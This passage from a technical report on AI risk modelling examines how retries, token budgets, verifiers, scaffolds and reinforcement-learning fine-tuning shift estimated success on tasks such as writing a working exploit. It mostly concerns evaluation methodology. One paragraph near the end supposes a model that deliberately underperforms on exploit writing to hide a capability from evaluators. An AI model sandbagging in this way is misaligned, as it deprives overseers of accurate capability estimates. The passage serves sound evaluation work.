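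Splitting the token budget across ten attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers questions without tools. Each answer needs few tokens, so a smaller budget per attempt limits the model little. On the other three benchmarks, an agent must explore a system, run code and repair mistakes, and ten attempts did better than one only near the largest budgets. In an extreme case, no model completed "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore probably all have failed, although one attempt of 100 million might have succeeded.

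The HealthBench figure probably overstates the benefit of splitting. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.38 as a success, and the model that graded the answers was noisy. The best of ten noisy scores tends to be one that the grader set too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel on average because they were about as often too high as too low, but that applies to an average score, not to the best of ten. The grader was much more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, where it passed only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models. Errors at that rate could account for at most about half a point of the 19-point gain there.

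On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into ten short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with the split than with one long attempt. With only six models, the trend is rough, but it has two plausible explanations. A model that makes better use of a long attempt has a larger γ, so it loses more when each attempt gets only a tenth of the budget. A more reliable model also gains less from retries, since they add nothing on tasks that a model always or never solves.

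The newer model's pass@k then starts higher and rises less with additional attempts, but its success rate rises more steeply with the number of tokens in a single attempt. An analyst who measured the benefit of restarts on last year's model and added it to this year's single-attempt result would count some of the improvement twice. However, these comparisons hold total tokens fixed. An attacker who can make ten full-length attempts never does worse with ten than with one, provided they can recognise a success.

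### Trading tokens for training

Using more tokens can also make up for less training, within limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published benchmark results for models with different amounts of training. On GPQA-Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that those trained with about 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, cited in the paper, that cutting training computation by a factor of ten requires 10 to 100 times as much computation at run time.

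This exchange rate varies, whereas it would be constant if training and tokens each added to ability in proportion to their logarithms. Scores level off beyond some number of tokens, so no budget brings a small model up to the best score of a much larger one. The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with nine times as much computation as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The comparisons across training levels are too crude to supply a γ for a fault tree, because they use the top-scoring models in each group, which differ in much besides training, and because they count tokens even though a small model uses less computation per token.

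Independent attempts by a weaker model can also substitute for a stronger one. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct equal total computation. The smaller model was more likely to produce at least one right answer on both sets of mathematics word problems and on the formal proofs, while the larger one almost always did better on competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. Restricting the strongest model may therefore not stop someone who can test each attempt automatically, although these models and prices are from 2024.

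### Feedback within an attempt

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model gained by submitting more than one answer, with and without being told whether each was right. For Humanity's Last Exam, they removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could solve by elimination. On the remaining questions, the share of attempts with a right answer rose after the first submission by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The reported ratios imply that both groups began at about 24%, so they ended at roughly 50% and 33%.

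Feedback had a smaller effect on other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, a statistically significant difference. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback had no clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. An agent that writes software or works at a command line can run its own code, so a message that its answer is wrong may add little to what it can already find out.

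The chance of success does not stay constant from one submission to the next. If each submission to Humanity's Last Exam independently had a 24% chance on every question, 13 submissions would bring the success rate to about 97%. With feedback, the success rate ended near 50%, and it took 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain. Some of the shortfall arises because questions differ in difficulty and the harder ones are left after each round. Models also stop producing new answers. Without feedback, 98% of the attempts on this benchmark ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 2% because the tokens ran out.

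The gain of 9.3 points without feedback still depends on someone who knows the answers, because an attempt counted as a success if any submission was right, and the model was not told which one was. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a right answer once they had it.

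### Picking out the attempt that worked

The same problem affects every pass@k figure. The evaluator has an answer key or a hidden test suite, but a user without one may have a hundred attempts, one of them right, and not know which to use. How well that user can pick out a right answer depends on their verifier's hit rate s, the chance that it accepts a right answer, and its false-alarm rate f, the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

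Of a large number of attempts, a share p are right, and the verifier accepts a share s of those. The other 1 − p are wrong, and it accepts a share f of those. The accepted attempts therefore make up ps + (1 − p)f of the total, and the share of them that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

In the exploit task, p = 0.01. If a verifier accepts every working exploit and 1% of the broken ones, the formula gives a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), or about one half, that an accepted exploit works. A verifier that is right 99% of the time on both working and broken exploits would do no better, because broken exploits are 99 times as common as working ones.

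Dividing the right accepted attempts by the wrong ones gives the odds that an accepted answer is right, [p/(1 − p)] × (s/f). On the logit scale this is

a(θ − b) + ln(s/f).

If a user keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, repeated attempts shift the logistic curve by exactly the same amount at every ability, as long as s and f stay the same. (The derivation of this logit form is original to this report.) The size of the shift depends on the verifier, not the number of attempts, and is 4.6 logits when s = 1 and f = 0.01. This limit on the gain from repeated attempts disappears as f approaches zero, and with a perfect verifier the chance of success keeps rising with k.

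Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limited number of attempts. The chance of ending up with a right answer is the share above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the k attempts, 1 − (1 − ps − (1 − p)f)^k. For the exploit task with s = 1:

| False-alarm rate f | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | ≈100% |
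| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 60.9% | 91.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 43.5% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The four verifiers give similar results on a single attempt but very different results after a thousand. An evaluator who tests a model and its verifier over a few attempts could easily miss this difference.

A verifier does less damage by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones. If it rejects half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, it doubles the average number of attempts needed but doesn't cap the success rate that repeated attempts can reach. With only one attempt, though, a strict verifier can lower the success rate. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent, using a language model to filter single attempts cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct changes and there was no second attempt.

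### How good real verifiers are

Research on this problem began largely with unit tests for code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked the accepted program against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their accepted programs were faulty. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation were free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be harder, and their accepted programs are more likely to be wrong. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

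Iyengar found that f rises with ability. On HumanEval, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so its accepted programs are still more often correct. Because f rises with θ, the shift of ln(s/f) shrinks as θ grows, and the curve for repeated attempts is flatter than the single-attempt curve. With scoring models instead of pass-or-fail tests, Iyengar could remove the effect by setting a separate threshold for each model.

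Language models are usually worse than tests at judging answers. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, a judge picked at random from eight accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A judge's acceptance therefore raises the log-odds that an answer is right by only 0.6 logits, less than a second attempt would add with a perfect verifier. At p = 0.01, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers would be right. These rates come from a model that often solved the problems, so they may differ on harder ones. Asking more judges barely helped, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. The judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, where taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the success rate over 64 attempts by 4.8 points. A 2026 review, *Checking the Checkers*, cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide only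 about as much information as two independent votes.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated evaluations and separate criteria all improved a model's ability to pick the best of several long agent runs. Even a check against the true answer can mislead at large k. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) examined problems that a model got right in at least one of 256 attempts but not by majority vote. When only one attempt gave the right answer, the paper estimates that its reasoning was wrong about 30% of the time.

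Many verifiers score each attempt, and the user sets the threshold for accepting one. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how accuracy changes as the user raises that threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer attempts, so the user has to generate more. Success after a few attempts depends on how the verifier scores typical answers, while success after very many depends on how well it separates right from wrong among the few highest-scoring answers. They prove that results up to any given budget are compatible with accuracy eventually reaching 100% or falling to zero, depending on the verifier. Even for verifiers whose accuracy never falls with more computation, the final accuracy could be anywhere from the last observed value to 100%. In their experiments on school mathematics, two verifiers gave almost identical results at first and then diverged. Forecasting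 success over many attempts therefore requires data on the verifier's rare errors, in addition to the small values of p that pass@k depends on.

### Immediate, slow and hidden outcomes

Some tasks give nearly perfect feedback on whether an attempt succeeded. For example, an attacker knows within seconds whether an exploit has opened a server. In such cases s is close to 1 and f is close to 0, so pass@k is a fair estimate of what k independent attempts would achieve. The attacker may first test on a private copy of the server software to get quick feedback without alerting anyone. But an exploit that works on the copy may fail on the target if the two are configured differently, which raises f.

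When an attack has several steps, the timing of feedback can matter more than the number of attempts. In the earlier ten-step example, retrying each step separately raised the chance of success from about 1% to 99%. The attacker can do this only if they can see after every step whether that step succeeded. If they see only the final outcome, they have to start each retry from the beginning.

Slow feedback limits how many attempts fit into the time available. Suppose it takes two weeks to find out whether a laboratory procedure worked. A hundred attempts made one after another would take almost four years. Running them side by side would save time, but the failure of one could not be used to improve another, and each would still require materials and staff. For tasks like this, k is hard to estimate from the token budget.

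Failures can also stay hidden. A program may pass every available test and still contain a flaw that appears months later, and wrong medical advice may sound right to a patient who cannot check it. According to AISI, extra computing power seems to help most where agents can check their work, as in software, cybersecurity and mathematics, and may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. An analyst who applies a pass@k figure from a benchmark with an answer key to a task with hidden failures therefore overstates how much retries help. In the exploit example, the 63% chance of success after 100 attempts falls to 9% if the user's own best check accepts one wrong answer in ten.

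## Scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning as changes in ability

Besides making more attempts or using larger token budgets, which don't change the system, users can improve the system by writing a better scaffold, adding tools or fine-tuning the model. An evaluator who has tested a model in a plain scaffold must therefore estimate how much better a more determined user could do. The most convenient assumption is that better elicitation adds a constant number of logits to ability.

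### Adding a scaffold's ability to a model's

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built this assumption into an item response model. They give each language model an ability θ_model and each scaffold an ability θ_scaffold, and set the probability that the pair solves a task of difficulty b to

p = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

They fitted the formula to public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. The two SWE-bench benchmarks use real software issues, and GSO tasks require agents to make programs run faster. The formula predicts how a model and a scaffold will do together, even if nobody has tested that pair, as long as each appears somewhere in the data.

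To check such predictions, Ge and colleagues held out some pairs and measured AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher p than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive formula scored 0.930 on new pairs, compared with 0.852 for simply using each task's average success rate. An ordinary item response model that had already seen the held-out results scored 0.949. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the three figures were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935. (The other two benchmarks test every model in the same scaffold, so they have no new pairs to predict.)

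The formula was less precise at predicting the size of a pair's ability. For 30 held-out pairs on SWE-bench Verified, its predictions before any testing differed from the abilities estimated from the full benchmark by 0.79 logits on average. That is about as accurate as testing the pair on ten random tasks, but an error of that size puts the odds of success off by a factor of 2.2.

AUC is also weak evidence for adding the two abilities rather than combining them some other way. An appendix compares eight ways of combining them, using individual results held out from SWE-bench Verified. The sum scored 0.939, as did a version that let some models benefit more than others from a good scaffold. Taking whichever ability was higher scored 0.937, although under that rule a scaffold weaker than its model adds nothing. The scores are probably this close because models differ far more than scaffolds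 do. Fitted model abilities run from −5.0 to 3.7, while all but one of the 72 scaffolds lie between −1.1 and 1.5. A formula can therefore rank most results correctly while being quite wrong about scaffolds.

The ability estimates for individual scaffolds also call for caution, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding model and scaffold abilities together may stop working as developers train models alongside specialized scaffolds.

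### What a gap between two averages measures

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives a commonly cited example of the gain from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. It solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it, a gain of 29 percentage points, or 1.2 logits.

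The gap between low-elicitation and high-elicitation scores depends on how hard people have tried to elicit good performance on the benchmark. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, a difference of 1.7 logits. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%, a difference of only 0.5 logits, and suggest that far less effort had gone into eliciting performance there. A small gap between public results may therefore mean that nobody has yet built a good scaffold.

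The gap also combines several kinds of effort. The best scaffolds often used more computation per task, and some included prompts written for that benchmark or retried failed solutions. An analyst who adds 1.2 logits for scaffolding and then applies the pass@k formula may count some retries twice.

Even apart from this, 1.2 logits is the difference between two averages and need not be the shift on any single task. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of hard, medium and easy tasks, with logits of −4, 0 and 4 for some model. Its average success rate is 50%. Adding 2 logits on every task raises the average to 67%, a gain of only 0.7 logits, because the model already solved nearly all the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

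The true shift behind the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore be much larger than 1.2 logits. It would have to be about 2.6 if it were the same on every task and difficulties followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 logits. This is an original calculation, since Pimpale and colleagues report only averages. The difference matters most on hard tasks. If p starts at 1%, a shift of 1.2 logits raises it to 3.2%, while a shift of 2.6 raises it to 12%.

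There may also be no common shift across tasks. The same two averages would result if the better scaffold made success certain on 44% of the previously impossible tasks and changed nothing else. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need each task's success rate under both scaffolds.

### Whether stronger models gain less

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more direct test, because every model attempted the same questions in the same three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each.

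The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. In planner-actor-rater, the model plans the work, then carries it out, then reviews the answer. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then follows the plan in a fresh prompt.

Starace fitted a logistic model with a separate difficulty for each question, so its coefficients estimate shifts with difficulty held fixed. Adding the published coefficients gives each model's shift relative to ReAct, in logits:

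| Model | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The numbers within a column differ by more than noise would explain (p < 0.0001), so a scaffold doesn't add the same constant for every model. Planner-then-executor, for example, multiplies the odds of success by 3.6 for Opus and cuts them by more than half for Haiku.

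Part of the difference from ReAct may come from tools, because the ReAct scaffold had a full web browser while the others had web search and a text editor. But the other two scaffolds had identical tools, and their ranking still depended on the model. On Level 2, Haiku answered 51% of questions correctly with planner-actor-rater and 25% with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 75% and 86%, respectively. Both differences are statistically significant. No pair of scaffold constants can reproduce this reversal, because the scaffold with the higher constant would be better for every model.

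Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On Level 1 this held within the Claude family, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the gap was largest for the strongest model. These figures leave out runs that a software fault ended early. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus on Level 2 is 14 points and the steady decline on Level 1 disappears. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, had the smallest gap on Level 2, at 6 points. The evidence does not support a general rule in either direction. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

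### Tools that unlock particular tasks

A scaffold can also change a single model's performance much more on some tasks than on others. With planner-actor-rater instead of ReAct, Opus's score rose from 56% to 84% on Level 2 but fell from 83% to 81% on Level 1. The Level 2 gain is 1.4 logits, calculated from the average scores, and an equal gain on Level 1 would have raised the score to about 95%.

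Tools are the extreme case. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks that a model solves half the time, and 20 that require a web page it cannot open. Its average is 40%. A browser raises the success rate on those 20 tasks to 50%, so the average rises to 50%, a gain of 0.4 logits. Adding 0.4 logits to the model's ability would give the wrong prediction for every task. The predicted rate would be 60% on the first 80, where the true rate is still 50%. It would remain 0% on the other 20, because adding any finite number of logits to a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

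It is more accurate to say that the browser lowered the difficulty of 20 tasks. In the notation of item response curves, the model becomes

p = σ(θ − b + d),

where d depends on both the task and the elicitation. That formula can describe any pattern of gains, but it has lost the convenience of a constant, because an evaluator must estimate d for each task or at least for each kind of task. Retries show the difference starkly. Without the browser, a thousand attempts at one of the 20 tasks all fail. With it, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

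In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested a very generous form of help and also found that its effect depended on the task. They gave scientific agents either the opening or nearly all of a successful earlier run and asked them to continue. On a task that followed a fixed workflow, such as predicting material properties with machine learning, agents given just one or two successful steps did better than the unaided agent. On tasks such as identifying the ions in a chemical sample, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

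### Reinforcement learning and crossing curves

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, an automatic checker scores the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Yang (2026) writes in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that the debate over what this training adds began with Yue and colleagues in 2025. Across six training algorithms, they found that the trained model did better on single attempts, but the base model (the same model before this training) overtook it by 256 attempts.

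A constant shift cannot produce that result. Write p for the base model's success rate on a task and q for the trained model's. If training adds c logits, with c above 0, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + c,

so q is higher than p on every task that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − q)^k, is then lower than (1 − p)^k for every k, and the same is true of the averages. The trained model stays ahead however many attempts both models get and however difficulty varies. The lead can shrink to almost nothing once both have solved nearly everything, so a base model that merely catches up is consistent with a constant shift. If the base model overtakes, training must have lowered the success rate on at least one task.

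Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a more general result. For any given success rate, each model has some share of tasks that fall below it. The two models' pass@k curves cross at most as many times as the difference between these shares changes sign as the given rate rises from 0 to 1. Under a constant shift, the difference never changes sign, so the curves don't cross.

Yang looked at individual tasks to see where the losses occur. Two problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest each had 14 successes in 128 attempts by the base model. After reinforcement learning, one had 105 successes and the other had none. If these observed rates were exact, training would raise average pass@1 on the two problems from 11% to 41%, but the base model would have the higher average pass@k for six or more attempts.

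On a larger set of 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model. DeepScaleR was 7.6 percentage points ahead with one attempt and 2.0 points behind with 128, while ProRL went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. For each model, the loss came from 33 problems, about 3% of the set, that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. On these problems the trained models usually finished normally and gave an answer, often repeating the same wrong one. When Yang removed the 33 problems, the trained models no longer fell behind.

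These results also show that a constant shift can fit the average and still be wrong for single tasks. Yang fitted a line relating the trained model's logit on each problem to the base model's. A constant shift would give a slope of 1 with no scatter. After allowing for scatter, the slope was 0.96 for DeepScaleR and 0.84 for ProRL, so on average harder problems gained at least as much as easier ones. But the scatter was large and accounted for much of the loss at large k. Replacing each problem's outcome with the average for its difficulty removed ProRL's crossing and delayed DeepScaleR's from 23 attempts to 51.

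### Whether longer or better training avoids the loss

Crossings are less general than early plots suggested. Yang re-tested nine publicly released models at the token limits evaluators commonly use. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Two models with 7 billion parameters also showed no statistically supported loss on the 1,060 problems. Token limits can hide or create a crossing. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's base model ran out of tokens on 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, and the curves did not cross. With about 32,000 tokens, they did. About 0.7 logits of ProRL's apparent advantage came from the base model being cut off at 8,000 tokens, and disappeared when the limit was raised to 16,000.

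One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. *ProRL* argues that prolonged training across many subjects lets a model solve problems its base model could not. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its starting model, and was ahead at every k tested. There were 33 problems that only the trained model solved and one that only the starting model did. However, the ProRL model is one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's mathematics test, so long training does not guarantee an advantage at large k on every set of problems.

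Liu's argument that more training cannot remove the reversal depends on strong assumptions. Liu treats training as moving probability between solution strategies the model already has. The proof also assumes that each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, and that the hardest problems rely on strategies with below-average success overall. Under these assumptions, raising success on some problems must lower it on others. Liu shows that training can improve success on every problem if one strategy is at least as good as the rest on all of them. The proof does not cover training that produces new strategies, which is what supporters of longer training have in mind.

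Changing the training method may help more than training for longer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves, where a small batch of training attempts often contains no success. A modified method that tries to preserve those rare successes improved on standard training in both pass@1 and success over many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable training curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It tests this by checking whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

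The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training method. Yang trained several copies of one small mathematics model and estimated their success rates on 3,000 new problems for up to 4,096 attempts. Four copies trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096, although the statistical evidence for this reversal was firm in only one case. A copy trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and was 24 problems ahead at 4,096. On single attempts, however, one of the reinforcement learning copies gained 23 percentage points, while the copy trained on worked solutions gained 12.

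An analyst should therefore avoid measuring the gain from fine-tuning on single attempts and carrying it over to thousands. In Yang's experiment, the training that looked best at k = 1 was slightly worse than no training at k = 4,096. (The loss there was at most 0.6% of the problems, which is small beside the gain at low k.)

### Unexpressed and withheld capabilities

Fine-tuning especially interests evaluators because a model may be able to do things that it rarely does when asked. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and colleagues that reinforcement learning may work less by adding knowledge than by activating or rearranging capabilities the base model already has. If so, a test before fine-tuning could greatly understate what the same model can do afterwards.

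Reinforcement learning has trouble reaching a capability that almost never appears, because it needs a success to reinforce. If the model's chance of success per attempt is p = 0.001 and it makes eight training attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is 0.8%. Training on worked solutions avoids this problem because the successful answers don't have to come from the model's own attempts. That may be one reason the two methods gave different results in Yang's experiment, although they also used different numbers of problems and training steps.

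A model that deliberately underperforms would violate the constant-shift assumption especially badly. For example, it might fail every attempt at exploit writing while doing its best on everything else. Fine-tuning that removed this reluctance would then produce a very large shift on exploit-writing tasks and almost none on the rest. Even many failures before fine-tuning would be weak evidence about p afterwards. The mathematics experiments above show that fine-tuning can reveal or suppress solutions to individual problems. They did not involve deliberate underperformance, so they don't show how reliably fine-tuning would uncover a capability that a model was hiding.

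Success after training on worked solutions can also be ambiguous, because the examples may have taught the model something new. This may not matter when forecasting what attackers could do, if they could obtain the same examples. It matters more to an evaluator who wants to know whether the earlier test showed the model's full ability at the time.

### Ability of the model or of the whole system

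People who treat ability as a property of the model regard elicitation as a correction to an imperfect measurement. METR takes roughly this approach when it describes its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, as Starace notes. Results from Ge and colleagues offer some support for this view. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, model abilities estimated from a single scaffold correlated at 0.974 with those estimated from the full mix, so the ordering of models was largely stable.

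Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model determines performance while the scaffold contributes little. They ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times, with three models in two scaffolds across eight domains. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation explained by the study's statistical model, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. But these shares depend on which models and scaffolds the study compared. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both scaffolds were fairly simple loops for using tools. A study with similar models and very different scaffolds could easily give the opposite ranking.

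The alternative view is that only a whole system of model, scaffold and budget has an ability. Starace concludes this from the GAIA results and treats a score from a single scaffold as an estimate for that scaffold, not a property of the model. The reversal between Haiku and Gemini is the best evidence for this view. A more basic argument is that a model with no scaffold cannot open a file or run a command, so on many agent tasks there is nothing to measure until someone supplies one.

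Jo and Wilson (2025) state the argument mathematically in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* They write a score as the sum of true ability, separate effects for wording, settings and context, and random error. They prove that if a benchmark's wordings are not an independent sample of the possible ones, any constant can be moved from ability to the wording effect without changing the predicted scores. Likewise, in the formula used by Ge and colleagues, raising every model's ability by one logit and lowering every scaffold's ability by one leaves every prediction unchanged. The data can be used to estimate differences between models, but a model's ability "by itself" depends on which scaffold is chosen as the reference.

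Jo and Wilson solve the problem for wording by averaging over many natural rephrasings of each question. Averaging over scaffolds is difficult because there is no obvious population of them to use. The average would also be of little use for estimating risk, since an attacker would look for the best scaffold available.

The two views lead to different safety margins. If ability belongs to the model, an evaluator can test the model in a standard scaffold and add a fixed number of logits for future improvements. For the exploit task, a margin of 1.2 logits raises p from 1% to 3.2%. The same margin would apply to every task and could carry over from one model to the next.

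If ability belongs to the whole system, a margin measured with one model, scaffold and set of tasks is only a rough guide to the margin with a different combination. Evaluators would need to repeat the comparison for each new model, using tasks like those that concern them and the strongest scaffold they can build. When a failure is caused by a missing tool, they should consider separately whether an attacker could supply it, because no margin in logits can represent the effect of adding the tool. They also can't assume the margin will shrink as models improve.

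Keeping the margin but treating it as uncertain is a workable compromise for many purposes. Suppose the shift on the exploit task has a mean of 1.2 logits and a standard deviation of 1. That standard deviation is plausible given the differences in the GAIA table. The calculation below is original and assumes the shift is normally distributed.

| Margin | Success in one attempt | Success in 100 attempts |
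|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 63% |
| Exactly 1.2 logits | 3.2% | 96% |
| 1.2 logits on average, standard deviation 1 | 4.9% | 88% |

Uncertainty about the shift raises the estimate for one attempt because a few large shifts would greatly increase a small probability. It lowers the estimate for 100 attempts at the same target because, as with any uncertainty about p, those attempts all share the same unknown shift. A fixed margin would therefore understate the risk from one attempt and overstate the risk from 100.

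## Defining a basic event per attempt or per campaign

An analyst who knows how a model performs with retries, longer runs and better tools still has to decide what a basic event in the fault tree represents. For "model produces working exploit", the analyst has three options. The event could be success in one attempt, which has a probability of 1% in the exploit example. It could be at least one success in a campaign, meaning all the attempts one actor makes towards one goal before succeeding, giving up or being stopped. With up to 100 independent attempts and a perfect verifier, the probability of at least one success is 63%. Or the analyst could record a function that gives the probability of success for any stated ability, target and effort.

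### The case for each definition

Testers can measure the per-attempt probability directly, without guessing how persistent an attacker will be, so analysts studying different attackers can all reuse it. But the harm rarely depends on a single attempt. The owner of a server suffers the same loss whether the exploit came from the attacker's first run or the sixtieth. The per-attempt probability also depends on how testers define an attempt. If they restart the model every hour, they will get a different probability than if they let it run for ten hours, even though the model and the total work are the same.

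The campaign probability matches the harm better, because the outcome at the top of the tree depends on whether the attacker ever gets a working exploit. The main objection is that the assumptions behind the number aren't visible in it. Someone who finds 63% in a tree two years later cannot tell that it was calculated for 100 attempts, or that attackers can now make 200, which would raise it to 87%. Testers also can't check it directly without running whole campaigns.

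A function keeps the effort visible. If effort consists of k independent attempts of T tokens each, the formulas above combine into

P(θ, b, k, T) = 1 − [1 − σ(a(θ + γ ln(T/T₀) − b))]^k.

If aγ is 0.65 for the exploit task, the value implied by AISI's example of a larger token budget, then using ten times the test's token budget raises the chance of success from 1% to 4.3% for one attempt and from 63% to 99% for a hundred attempts. A fuller calculation would include the scaffold, the verifier's error rates and the chance of detection.

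The function needs values, such as γ, that may not have been measured for the task in question, and a formula can make guesses look like measurements. A fault tree also needs a number in each box, which the analyst can get by choosing an attacker and calculating the campaign probability for that attacker's effort. If the effort or the model later changes, the analyst can recalculate the number instead of guessing how someone arrived at it. The function seems the best of the three options when there is enough evidence to estimate its values roughly.

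### Demands, periods and threat events

Reliability engineers have long separated failure per demand from failure over a period. An emergency generator may fail to start when the power goes out, which engineers describe with a probability per demand, or break down while running, which they describe with a rate per hour. If a generator fails to start once in 100 demands and breaks down once in 1,000 hours of running, it has about a 3.3% chance of failing at some point in a 24-hour outage. Roughly 1 percentage point of that comes from failure to start and the rest from breakdown. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, likewise uses a probability of failure on demand for systems that rarely have to act and a failure rate per hour for those in constant use.

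The amount of risk a limit allows depends on its unit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation regulator's limit of less than one failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. This hourly limit allows a ten-hour flight ten times the risk of a one-hour flight, whereas a limit per flight would allow both the same risk.

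An attempt resembles a demand, and a campaign resembles a period of operation. The distinction matters more for attacks because attackers choose how many attempts to make and have good reason to continue after a failure, whereas a power cut usually places only one demand on the generator.

Security analysts have a similar scheme called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. FAIR breaks risk down into the frequency of threat events, vulnerability (the probability that a threat event leads to a loss) and the size of the loss. A threat event can be one run of an exploit or a month-long effort against one company, as long as the frequency and the vulnerability refer to the same kind of event.

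### Matching frequencies to probabilities

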